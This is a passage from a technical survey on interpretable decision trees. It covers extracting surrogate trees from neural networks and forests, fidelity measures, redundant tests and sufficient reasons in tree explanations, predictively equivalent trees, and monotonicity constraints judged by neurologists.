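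With a list like this, a program can check the trees for any property that would have been hard to include in the original score, such as never using a certain attribute, using symptoms before expensive tests, or having a short average path. Arslan and colleagues took the ten million most accurate trees for one problem and compared how fairly each treated two groups of people. The same search could use the leaf accuracy measure from Nemecek's group to avoid trees with one very unreliable leaf.

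The list also helps settle arguments about a single attribute. If a doctor objects to a test and hundreds of equally good trees omit it, the doctor can use one of those. If every good tree contains the test, removing it will reduce accuracy, and the doctor may want to find out why it matters. Arslan's group found that a single tree can be a poor guide to an attribute's importance. They ranked attributes by how much worse the trees became without them. The top five attributes based on the 100 best trees closely matched the top five based on the 10,000 best in 26 of 29 data sets, compared with 19 when they used only the single best tree.

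Nobody can read a million trees, and many of them will differ only in a minor test near a leaf. A practical procedure is to filter the trees by the expert's requirements and then show perhaps five that differ near the root. The trees use only the available attributes, so none will contain a missing concept such as "the white king is in the way". Choosing among many trees is also another chance to pick one that fits the training data by luck, so the chosen tree needs to be tested on cases that weren't used to grow or select trees.

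## Extracting a readable tree from a more complex model

Sometimes the most accurate model is more complex than a single tree. It may be a neural network, which calculates its answer from thousands of numerical weights; a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees; or a control policy, a program that has learned to steer a machine. If a tree trained directly on the data is nearly as accurate, a specialist is better off with that tree. If it isn't, or if the complex model is already in use and someone has to check it, one can train a small surrogate tree to imitate the model. This only requires running the model on chosen cases and recording its answers, so it works even when nobody can inspect the model's inner workings.

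### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the model, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 new patients as ill or healthy and is right about 900 of them. A surrogate agrees with it on 950, so its fidelity is 95%:

| | Surrogate agrees | Surrogate disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (900) | 860 | 40 |
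| Model wrong (100) | 90 | 10 |

The surrogate is right about 860 + 10 = 870 patients, an accuracy of 87%, and it copies 90 of the model's 100 errors. Copying these errors is useful if the tree is meant to describe the model, because a specialist who spots a mistaken branch has found a fault in the model. But if a doctor uses the tree for diagnosis, the copied errors are 90 wrong diagnoses. A tree trained on the true classes might be right about 880 patients but agree with the model on only 860, which would make it more useful for diagnosis but a worse description of the model.

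People often study a surrogate to find out why a model fails, so *NN2Rules* (2022) measures fidelity separately on the cases the model gets wrong. In the example, that figure is 90%. High fidelity doesn't guarantee good predictions. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict numbers and found that, in several cases, surrogates that closely matched the network predicted worse than simple linear formulas fitted directly to the data.

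Fidelity can also be high simply because one class is common. If a model classifies 95% of patients as healthy, a tree with a single "healthy" leaf has a fidelity of 95% but explains nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance, and this tree's kappa is zero. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires rules that imitate large pretrained models to have, among other criteria, a kappa of at least 0.8 and an accuracy within three percentage points of the model's. These thresholds seem reasonable for trees too.

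### TREPAN

In 1996 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced a program called TREPAN that extracts trees from neural networks. An ordinary tree program has fewer and fewer cases to work with as it moves down the tree, so it often chooses the lower tests badly. TREPAN can invent new cases and have the network classify them. It works as follows:

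1. Run the training cases through the network and replace their true classes with the network's answers.
2. Start with a single leaf. At each step, expand the leaf with the highest value of

   reach × (1 − fidelity)

   where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the leaf.
3. If fewer than 1,000 training cases reach that leaf, invent more. Draw a value for each attribute from its distribution in the training data, keep to the conditions on the path, and have the network classify the result.
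4. Choose the test that best separates the network's answers.
5. Leave a leaf alone once the network almost always gives the same class there. Stop completely at a chosen number of tests, which was 15 in the experiments.

TREPAN scores each leaf by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by one minus its fidelity to the original model, and it splits the highest-scoring leaf first. A leaf that 40% of cases reach, with a fidelity of 95%, scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A leaf that 10% reach, with a fidelity of 70%, scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so TREPAN splits it sooner. A leaf that 0.5% reach scores 0.0025 even if its fidelity is 50%, so TREPAN may hit the limit on tree size before splitting it.

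TREPAN's tests can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold". An ordinary tree needs five yes-no tests to express that. On four problems, the results were:

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests, C4.5 | Tests, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
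| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, although the difference on promoters (stretches of DNA that help to switch on genes) was not statistically significant. They also had fewer tests, but that count understates their complexity because each test may contain several conditions. TREPAN's protein tree has 36 conditions in total against C4.5's 155, while its promoter tree has 23.8 against 11.2. Craven and Shavlik used these counts to argue that their trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but did not test the trees on readers. According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), the compound tests also make TREPAN harder to apply to problems with many attributes, and several later programs replaced them with ordinary tests.

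### Inventing more realistic cases

TREPAN draws each attribute separately, so it can generate impossible cases, such as a pregnant man. The network still classifies these cases, and the tree may waste tests on them. Bastani and colleagues reduce this problem by describing the training data as a mixture of clusters, each with its own typical values and spread. They draw each generated case from one cluster, so its attributes are more likely to belong together, although impossible combinations can still occur.

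Their program then grows the tree one leaf at a time. For each leaf, it draws new cases that satisfy the conditions on the path to that leaf, has the model classify them, and picks the test that best separates the model's answers. It drew a fixed 1,000 cases per leaf for the diabetes forest and 200 for the pole-balancing policy. An older method, by Breiman and Shang, draws cases from the whole distribution and throws away those that don't reach the leaf. If one case in 500 reaches a deep leaf, that method has to draw about half a million cases to get 1,000. Bastani's program draws only cases within the limits that the path sets.

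The extracted trees had higher fidelity than CART's in all 12 comparisons, but often only slightly. Some of the classification results appear below as F1 scores, with the model's answers taken as correct.

| Problem | Model | Bastani's program | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin disease | neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
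| Prostate cancer | forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |

The most useful result came from the diabetes tree that a physician reviewed. The physician guessed that patients with diagnoses unrelated to diabetes had a lower predicted risk because they had recently seen a doctor, and the records supported this. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no earlier visits had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital that relied on the forest might therefore have ended preventive care for patients who were benefiting from it. A list of the forest's 40 most influential attributes contained none of the unrelated diagnoses, because they matter only among patients over 50 with high cholesterol.

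The forest predicted the true classes poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24. Even a surrogate that matched it perfectly would have predicted just as poorly, so the tree was useful for finding faults but not for screening patients.

A more recent program, TREPAC, estimates how many cases and tests it needs to guarantee that the tree is probably close to the model. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) uses it to look for gender bias in language models. One could also give the model's answers on a set of cases to a program that searches for optimal trees, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests. That would produce the tree of a given size that best matches the model on those cases.

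### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

Adding more invented cases won't help if the model's behavior is too complicated for a small tree. A tree divides cases with straight cuts on one attribute at a time, while a network can separate them along a curve. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested surrogates that only had to imitate a network near one case. Even there, the fidelity of ordinary trees leveled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers.

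The network itself can be made simpler while it learns. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) call their method tree regularization. The network learns by minimizing

prediction error + λ × average path length of the surrogate tree

where λ sets how much a long path costs. The difficulty is that networks learn through small adjustments to their weights, and a tree changes in jumps, so there is no gradual slope to follow. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, smaller network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. They regularly extract real trees to keep the estimates accurate.

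They tested the method on records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 people with HIV, and on speech recordings. Among networks that short trees could imitate, those trained this way predicted better than both networks with standard penalties and trees trained directly on the data. Fidelity ranged from 81% to 93% across the medical tasks.

A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because its tests all concerned breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital oddly predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with it. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that the data lacked an important variable. But fidelity was also lowest on this task, at 81%, so the odd branches may have been faults of the surrogate tree and not of the network. Running the network on patients from those branches would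 show whether it makes the same predictions.

Schaaf and colleagues use a simpler penalty that needs no second network. It pushes each unit in the network to depend on few inputs, and different units to depend on different inputs. This makes the network's boundaries more like a tree's straight cuts. On 100,000 hospital records of diabetes patients, fidelity rose from 81% without the penalty to 92% or 97%, depending on the version of the penalty. Training was 30 to 70 times faster than with tree regularization, which they could not get to work on their larger data sets.

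Both methods require control over training, so they can't be used to explain a finished model. They also change the model. If the simpler network is less accurate, some of the accuracy given up for readability is lost in the network instead of the tree. A fidelity score doesn't measure that loss, because it only compares the tree with the network.

### Converting a forest exactly

A forest consists of trees, so a single tree can give the same answer as the forest in every possible case. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) describes a program that finds the smallest such tree. The forest's cutoffs divide all possible cases into boxes, and its answer never changes inside a box. For example, three cutoffs on one attribute and four on another make 4 × 5 = 20 boxes. The program finds the smallest tree for each group of neighboring boxes, combining the trees for small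 groups into trees for larger ones.

The problem is NP-hard, and so is merely checking that a given tree matches a forest. The program still managed forests of ten trees, each at most three tests deep. The table gives the average number of leaves, first for the shallowest exact tree and then after removing every test that has no training cases on one side:

| Data set | Leaves in forest | Leaves in exact tree | After removal | Accuracy of forest | Accuracy after removal |
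|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Credit | 47.3 | 71.3 | 15.8 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Pulsars | 42.6 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Average of all six | 51.2 | 567.0 | 32.8 | 80.4% | 80.3% |

A tree that reproduces its forest exactly is usually far too large to read, although the pulsar tree is smaller than its forest. Minimizing leaves instead of depth reduces the average to 227 leaves and the breast cancer tree to 890, which is still too many to read. Many of these leaves only reproduce the forest's votes on cases that never occur, such as pregnant men. Removing them lowers accuracy very little, but the tree is then no longer guaranteed to match the forest, since a future patient could fall into a region with no training data. These forests were also small, and many in practical use have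 hundreds of deeper trees.

### Trees that test named concepts

All these methods assume that the model's inputs mean something to a reader. A tree that tests the brightness of single pixels in a camera image would be useless to that reader. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a layer of named concepts between the image and the tree. The tree chooses the next action of a robot arm doing kitchen tasks, such as opening the microwave, based on statements like "bread inside microwave".

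A language model proposes the concepts for each task, and the researchers remove any that are ambiguous, irrelevant or impossible to see, leaving 11 to 21 per task. A second AI model that can interpret images marks each concept as true or false in each training image. A small network then learns to estimate the concepts from an image, and an ordinary decision-tree algorithm learns to choose the action from those estimates.

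The completion rates below measure how much of a task's sequence of actions the program chose correctly before its first mistake. The alternatives were a weighted sum of the same concepts and an image-reading AI model that chose actions directly.

| Task | AI model alone | Weighted sum | Tree | Tests in tree | Tests per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put away fruit and snacks | 43.1% | 100.0% | 94.9% | 8.0 | 3.2 |
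| Heat bread | 68.0% | 79.7% | 84.6% | 12.6 | 3.8 |
| Serve cola | 19.6% | 87.3% | 95.1% | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Brew coffee | 5.5% | 18.2% | 37.1% | 55.4 | 5.8 |

Three of these trees are small enough for someone to follow, and their paths are short. The coffee tree is large and usually fails before the task is half done. Wen and colleagues don't report testing the trees with readers.

The tree in ConceptTree learns from an expert's choices of action and then makes the decisions itself, so it isn't a surrogate in the strict sense and fidelity doesn't apply. The opaque part is the network that estimates the concepts. In one failure, the bread was already in the microwave, but the network estimated that concept at 0.555, just under the tree's cutoff of 0.578, so the tree chose to open the door when it should have closed it. Reading the path was enough to find the fault, and changing that one value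 to 1 corrected the choice.

The concept names can also become misleading. The network learns from the correct actions as well as the concept labels, and giving the actions more weight raised the coffee score to 80% with a deeper tree. But on other tasks, too much weight distorted the concepts and hurt performance. An estimate labeled "cup empty" may then partly mean "time to pour", which a reader couldn't tell from the tree. Anyone who uses this approach should check the concept estimates against pictures that people have labeled.

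### Whether to explain the model or replace it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against surrogates wherever a decision could seriously harm someone. An explanation of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. A surrogate with 90% fidelity misrepresents the model in one case in ten. Anyone checking a surrogate's explanations also has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

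Rudin's more serious objection is that a surrogate can match a model's predictions while relying on different information. US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to its predictions, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that two language models with matching predictions didn't necessarily rely on the same parts of the input.

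Invented cases provide some protection against this. If a program varies race and keeps everything else fixed, a model that ignores race will not change its answers, so a surrogate that uses race will lose fidelity. TREPAN's unrealistic cases help here because it draws attributes separately, which breaks the correlations between them. But getting the model's answers on invented cases requires access to the model, which ProPublica didn't have.

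Philosophers have defended surrogates by comparing them with scientific models. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science routinely uses deliberate distortions, and tries to distinguish acceptable ones from deceptive ones. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that an approximation can still provide understanding if its users know where it differs from the model. The paper adds that a directly trained tree is also an approximation, since it simplifies the world. This is true, but the comparison misses part of Rudin's point. A defendant who receives a directly trained tree can see exactly how it produced the decision, even if the tree is wrong about the world, whereas a surrogate may misrepresent how the original model produced it.

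Researchers disagree about how often a readable model is accurate enough. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and interpretable results led to larger improvements. For predicting arrests, three rules about age and past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin had not come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Bastani and colleagues, by contrast, say that a readable model is often less accurate, and Wu's directly trained trees were noticeably less accurate than the networks.

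*On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) has evidence for both positions. The task is to predict what kinds of roots a polynomial has from its coefficients. For cubic polynomials, a network using the raw coefficients was 98.5% accurate. A tree that could test the right ratio of coefficients was 100% accurate, with a cutoff of 3.999 where the theoretical value is 4. For polynomials of higher degree, automatic searches for a readable rule fell short of the networks. A readable model may therefore need an attribute that someone must first invent, as Shapiro's experts did for chess. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen raise the possibility that neither approach works for text and images, because surrogates may explain too little and readable models may not scale.

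The TREPAN results suggest a compromise, which is to extract a tree from the network, use it for the decisions and discard the network. On heart disease, C4.5 was 71% accurate, the network 84.5%, and TREPAN's tree 81.8% with about 12 tests. So a fairly accurate small tree existed, and C4.5 had failed to find it. Rudin's objection doesn't apply once the network is discarded, because the tree is no longer used to explain another model and only has to be accurate on new cases.

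If the complex model has to stay in use, the surrogate tree can still help find faults, as the diabetes tree showed, but it is much weaker as a justification for a decision about one person. One can at least run both models on that person's case and withhold the tree's explanation if their outputs differ. Even when both give the same output, they may have reached it in different ways.

### How a bad surrogate shows itself

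A surrogate tree can have high overall fidelity and still disagree with the model on most cases of a rare kind. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test patients have an unusual condition, and the surrogate disagrees with the model on 15 of them and on nobody else. Its fidelity is 98.5% overall but 25% for those 20 patients. TREPAN makes such failures more likely because it expands rarely used branches last.

One defense is to print a fidelity figure beside every leaf. *ReasonX* (2026) defines fidelity at a leaf as the estimated probability that the model and the surrogate give the same answer there. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) also recommends marking the regions where a surrogate is unreliable. But if the 20 patients are scattered among large leaves, no leaf's figure will look bad. The specialist should therefore name the rare groups that matter, and someone should measure fidelity for each one.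 Having few real patients matters less than usual here, because the model can classify as many realistic invented ones as the test needs.

The other warning sign is a tree that changes when someone repeats the extraction. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and compared them node by node. With 2,000 invented cases for each test, an average of 52% of the nodes had the same attribute and cutoff. With 20,000, 67% did, compared with 25% for Breiman and Shang's method. Even with 20,000 cases, about a third of the nodes differed, so an expert shouldn't attach much meaning to any single node.

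Retraining the model can also change the extracted tree. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks with the same settings but different random starting weights, and extracted a tree from each. In one experiment on the mushroom data, the trees matched their own networks almost perfectly, but all ten gave the same classification for only 52% of the mushrooms. A single failed network may explain this low figure. About 52% of the mushrooms are edible, so one network that classified every mushroom as edible would be enough to produce it. The usual fidelity score would not have revealed the failure, because it measures only how closely a tree matches its network.

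## Explaining one decision without redundant tests

Whether a tree comes from data or from another model, the expert who uses it often only wants to know why a particular case got its answer. The tests on the path to the leaf are the natural explanation, but they can include some that made no difference to the answer.

Here is a tree for "A or B" that tests A first:

```
A?
    yes -> positive
    no  -> B?
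               yes -> positive
               no  -> negative
```

If A is false and B is true, the path is "A is false, B is true, so positive", but B being true is enough to guarantee the answer. A is on the path only because the tree had to test something first. Someone who takes the path as an explanation might wrongly conclude that A has to be false.

The umbrella tree has the same fault. If you are under an awning in the rain, the path is "wet, sheltered, so leave it", but being sheltered is enough to decide that in any weather. If you are in the open and already soaked, the path has three tests, but only the last is needed.

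*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) discusses a published tree that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. For a 25-year-old with two prior offenses and no juvenile crimes, it predicts that he will. The path to this prediction includes the absence of juvenile crimes, so his clean juvenile record is listed as a reason to expect a new offense. His age and prior offenses are enough for the prediction, which would be the same if he had a juvenile record.

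### Finding a sufficient reason

A sufficient reason is a set of the case's attribute values that fixes the class whatever the other values are, and that stops doing so if you remove any one of them. When A is false and B is true, the only sufficient reason is "B is true". To find one from a path:

1. Start with all the conditions on the path. If the path tests an attribute several times, combine the results into one condition, such as "two or three prior offenses".
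2. Drop one condition.
3. Check whether a case that meets the remaining conditions could reach a leaf of another class. At a test of an attribute with no remaining condition, follow every branch.
4. If it could, restore the condition. Otherwise leave it out.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other conditions.

OSDT, one of the programs that search for optimal trees, produced this tree for deciding whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe:

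```
Is X in the center?
  yes -> won
  no  -> Is X in the top left?
    yes -> Is X in the bottom left?
      yes -> won
      no  -> Is X in the top right?
        yes -> won
        no  -> not won
    no  -> Is X in the bottom right?
      no  -> not won
      yes -> Is X in the bottom left?
        yes -> won
        no  -> Is X in the top right?
          yes -> won
          no  -> not won
```

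Suppose X has the two right-hand corners but not the center or the other corners. The path has five tests and ends in "won". The procedure goes as follows:

| Condition dropped | Can a case now reach "not won"? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| X is not in the center | no | leave out |
| X is not in the top left | no | leave out |
| X is in the bottom right | yes | restore |
| X is not in the bottom left | no | leave out |
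| X is in the top right | yes | restore |

The sufficient reason is that X has both right-hand corners. Any player can see that this isn't enough to win, because O may have the square between them. A sufficient reason guarantees only that the tree will give this answer, which can still be wrong, as this tree is only 83% accurate. But it makes the mistake much easier to spot, because the player has two conditions to check instead of five.

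One pass through the conditions is enough, because dropping more of them can only make more leaves reachable, so a condition that the procedure has restored will still be necessary at the end. The order can affect which reason the procedure finds, so it makes sense to try dropping the conditions that mean least to the expert first. The result isn't always the shortest reason, and finding the shortest is NP-hard even for a single tree.

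The procedure is fast because a tree lists all its leaves. Each check takes at most one pass through the tree, so the total work is at most the number of nodes times the number of attributes. In a forest, a case reaches a leaf in every tree, so the program has to consider combinations of leaves. Izza and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds to remove the redundancy from a tree that had taken 70 seconds to learn.

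This procedure never changes the tree's prediction, whereas Quinlan's conversion to rules can, because it drops conditions on statistical grounds. The procedure also never widens a condition, so the young defendant's explanation still includes "two or three prior offenses", even though four would lead to the same prediction.

### How common redundant tests are

Izza and colleagues examined trees for 67 public data sets. They used two programs: IAI, which aims to produce interpretable trees, with a depth limit of six, and an older program, ITI, with pruning. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's contained at least one unnecessary attribute. The figures for IAI varied widely:

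| Data set | Paths | Paths with redundancy | Average share of attributes unnecessary on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 22 | 86% | 45% |
| Shapiro's rook ending | 25 | 80% | 33% |
| Mushrooms | 20 | 80% | 24% |
| Income of adults | 42 | 33% | 25% |
| COMPAS | 39 | 17% | 17% |
| Handwritten digits | 61 | 0% | none |

Larger trees can have a much higher share of redundant paths. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, compares two trees for a mortality data set. IAI's tree had 56 paths, 8% of them redundant. ITI's tree had 433 paths, 61% of them redundant, and was only two percentage points more accurate. In a very deep tree for thyroid disease, one path of 40 tests could be reduced to conditions on five or six attributes, partly by combining repeated tests of the same attribute.

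Searching for the best tree doesn't eliminate redundant tests. In published trees from OSDT and its successor GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained redundant tests, including six of the eight paths in the tic-tac-toe tree. Izza and colleagues also checked 24 trees printed in textbooks, surveys and research papers, and every tree had at least one such path.

For some concepts, no learning program could avoid redundant tests. Suppose a case is positive if any of ten attributes is true. Whichever attribute the tree tests first, a "no" leaves the same problem with nine attributes, then eight, and so on. An accurate tree must therefore have a positive path with ten tests, of which only the last matters. The underlying cause is that a case can have several sufficient reasons, as when A and B are both true and each is enough for "A or B", but the tree has to send the case to a single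 leaf. Izza and colleagues prove that only a narrow class of functions has trees without redundancy.

### Different trees for the same function

A tree for "A and B" can test A first or B first. The two trees give the same answer in every case, so they are predictively equivalent. The order of the tests therefore doesn't reflect anything about the subject, but a reader may well assume that the attribute at the root matters most.

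In the tic-tac-toe tree, the sufficient reasons for "won" are the center, or any two corners on the same side of the board. All four corners play the same role, but the order of the tests hides this. The tree tests the top left near the root and the bottom right on only one branch, so a reader would have to compare several paths to notice the symmetry.

McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, counted how often such duplicates occur among near-optimal trees. They listed every tree up to three tests deep whose score was within 0.02 of the best. They then removed trees with a pointless final test (one where both answers lead to the same class), and finally all but one of each group of equivalent trees. The averages were:

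| Data set | All near-optimal trees | Without pointless final tests | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupons | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

An expert who chooses from a list of near-optimal trees may therefore be comparing several versions of the same tree. Removing the duplicates first would save time, but the expert might still prefer one version for its order of questions.

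An attribute's measured importance can also differ between equivalent trees. One common measure adds up how much each test on the attribute reduces the mixture of classes. If A and B are each true half the time, the attribute tested second in a tree for "A and B" scores twice as high as the one tested first. Swapping the tests reverses the ranking, although the tree's predictions stay the same.

Ignoring the order of the tests helps when values are missing. If A is unknown and B is false, a reader who starts with A gets stuck, even though "A and B" is false either way. McTavish and colleagues deleted half the values at random from four data sets. By checking whether the known values already determined the class, they could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as by following the path, without guessing any values.

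The same idea can save money on tests. Cendrowska's optician could skip the tear test for an older patient who is long-sighted and astigmatic, because lenses are unsuitable for her whatever the result. McTavish and colleagues trained a program to choose the next test by its cost and stop as soon as the answer was certain. The program lowered the average cost on all four data sets. The costs were random numbers from 1 to 10, so the experiment doesn't show how much a real clinic would save.

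### The dispute over how to compare trees

To detect equivalent trees, McTavish and colleagues reduce each tree to a short list of conditions for each class. They use the Quine-McCluskey method from the 1950s, which finds all the sufficient reasons for a class, then picks the smallest set that covers every case. Two trees are equivalent if their lists match. McTavish and colleagues prove that this works as long as the program sorts the reasons and always makes the same choice between equally short lists. They acknowledge that simplification is hard, but argue that it is efficient for trees with few leaves.

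Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object that the method can be extremely slow. They constructed a series of trees in which every six extra nodes roughly double the number of sufficient reasons. The software that McTavish's group used took 46 minutes on a tree with 39 nodes, and had not finished one with 45 nodes after more than 41 hours. These trees were designed to be difficult, but when McTavish's group tried deeper trees on ordinary data, the simplification failed to finish within 12 hours on two data sets, and they had to use a looser version. They also added a much faster method for missing values, which doesn't need the simplification.

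The other objection concerns correctness. Some functions have two shortest lists, and if the program picks a different one for each tree, it will report that two equivalent trees differ, though it can't report that two different trees are equivalent. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept the proof under its stated conditions but argue that ordinary software may not guarantee the same choice every time. They note that McTavish's group inspected and tested the software for this, but don't regard that as a formal guarantee. They give an example of a function with two shortest lists, but no pair of trees that the program misjudged.

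Their own method compares each path in one tree with every path in the other that leads to a different class. The trees are equivalent unless some case could follow both paths in one of these pairs. The comparison took 3.7 seconds for trees with 1,203 nodes and just under eight minutes for trees with 6,003.

Comparing paths is the better way to detect duplicates because it is fast on large trees and never requires choosing between lists. But the short list is still useful for small trees because people can read it. For example, "the center, or two corners on the same side" is easier to understand than a tree with seven tests.

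### Growing trees with short explanations

Another approach is to grow a tree whose paths need few distinct conditions, rather than remove conditions from the explanation afterward. Park and colleagues cite a measure by Souza and colleagues called explanation size, which is the number of distinct attributes on a path. A path that tests only TSH, three times, has an explanation size of one, because a doctor can combine the three results into a single range. A program that keeps this number low would tend to reuse an attribute rather than add a new one, which suits an expert who has to understand or pay for each measurement.

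This reduces the number of attributes in an explanation but doesn't ensure that all of them matter. The path "A is false, B is true" has an explanation size of two, but its sufficient reason has only one condition. Limiting depth has the same weakness. Izza and colleagues found that a third of IAI's paths were redundant even with a depth limit of six, and that raising the limit would usually have increased that share. Unnecessary conditions are therefore worth removing even from trees grown to have short paths.

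### Whether a tree explains itself

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving succinct explanations. This goes too far for small trees. A path with redundant tests still guarantees the tree's answer, and in IAI's trees such paths typically contained only one or two unnecessary attributes. The researchers also didn't test whether shorter explanations help readers.

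The path shows how the tree reached its answer, but the reader still has to work out which tests mattered, so the usual claim that a tree explains itself is also too strong. Piltaver's "explain" task included this kind of judgment, and students got 17% of the answers wrong on trees with at most 11 leaves. On larger trees, a program should identify the tests that mattered. The path is still worth showing, because a reader can check it by following one branch, whereas checking a sufficient reason means looking at other branches.

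Another difficulty is that one case can have many sufficient reasons. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an example with seven attributes, all true, where the first six form three pairs. The answer changes if the seventh attribute becomes false or if both attributes in any pair become false. A sufficient reason therefore needs the seventh attribute and one from each pair, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible reasons. With more pairs, the number soon becomes too large to list.

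Some of these reasons will mean little to an expert. Suppose that in the tic-tac-toe tree, X has all four corners but not the center. The path tests the center, the top left and the bottom left. The two right-hand corners are also a sufficient reason, although the path tests neither. Izza and colleagues consider such a reason uninformative about the path, so they use only attributes that the path tests. That shortens the list, but one path of ten tests in a tree for an insurance data set still had 39 sufficient reasons.

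A reason can also contain a condition that an expert knows is unnecessary. The definition covers every combination of values, including impossible ones, so the procedure may keep a condition only to exclude a patient who could never exist. One of Izza's algorithms accepts rules that exclude impossible combinations, but an expert has to supply those rules.

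## Having domain experts review and correct the tree

A neurologist can understand every test in a short tree and still refuse to use it because they don't find it believable. The comprehension tests described earlier measure only understanding. Specialists commonly complain that a test contradicts what they know, that a familiar factor is missing, or that the tree changes whenever someone adds a few cases. They are sometimes wrong, but each complaint can be checked against the data.

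### Tests that point the wrong way

Many attributes have a known direction of effect. For example, more mistakes on a memory test should never count as evidence against dementia. A monotonicity constraint requires the tree to use an attribute only in its known direction.

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, found many violations in rules that screen for early dementia. Their data came from an Alzheimer's registry and included answers to two standard questionnaires, along with each patient's age, sex and education. Doctors normally add up the mistakes and compare the total with a cutoff. The researchers' program, FOCL, instead learned ordered lists of rules, such as this one from 300 patients:

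```
1. Normal if the patient has more than 5 years of education
      and does not know the date
      and does not know the name of a nearby street
2. Otherwise normal if the patient needed more than
      2 repetitions to learn an address
      and is over 86
3. Otherwise normal if the patient has more than 9 years of education
      and made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address
4. Otherwise impaired
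```

Suppose a 75-year-old with six years of education makes five mistakes recalling the address. If she knows neither the date nor the street, the first line classifies her as normal. If she knows the date, no earlier line applies, and the last line classifies her as impaired.

A tree has this fault if changing one attribute in the direction of higher risk, with every other attribute held fixed, ever moves the answer toward lower risk. A program can check all cases by comparing pairs of leaves. It looks for a patient at an "impaired" leaf who could reach a "normal" leaf just by growing older or making more mistakes. Standard programs such as CART and C4.5 don't prevent this fault, and they can produce a tree that has it even when the training data contain no violations.

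Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why wrong-way tests appear. Some come from chance or from errors in the data, such as a misdiagnosed patient, a wrongly scored answer or a lucky guess at the day of the week. Chance and errors do the most damage late in a rule or low in a tree, where few cases remain. Other wrong-way tests appear when several tests are about equally informative and the program picks an odd one because it scores slightly higher.

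Pruning helps with the first problem, but not enough. FOCL's full lists had an average of 18.6 tests, of which 12.1 pointed the wrong way. Pruning reduced the average to 4.65 tests, but 2.13 of those still pointed the wrong way.

### What the neurologists would accept

The researchers then specified which direction each attribute should act in, and FOCL excluded any test that violated this. They measured accuracy over 50 random splits of the data, each with 210 training patients and 105 test patients.

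FOCL learned one list with the constraints and one without for each of 16 random samples of 200 patients. Two neurologists saw all 32 lists on separate sheets in random order, and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one when screening patients.

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new patients | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Tests per list | 4.65 | 4.30 |
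| Wrong-way tests per list | 2.13 | 0 |
| Average rating, neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Average rating, neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both neurologists clearly preferred the constrained lists, which were just as accurate. Their ratings also correlated more strongly with the number of wrong-way tests (0.43 and 0.62) than with the total number of tests (0.21 and 0.02). Two lists of similar size can therefore differ a lot in how acceptable they are, but size may still matter, because all the lists were short.

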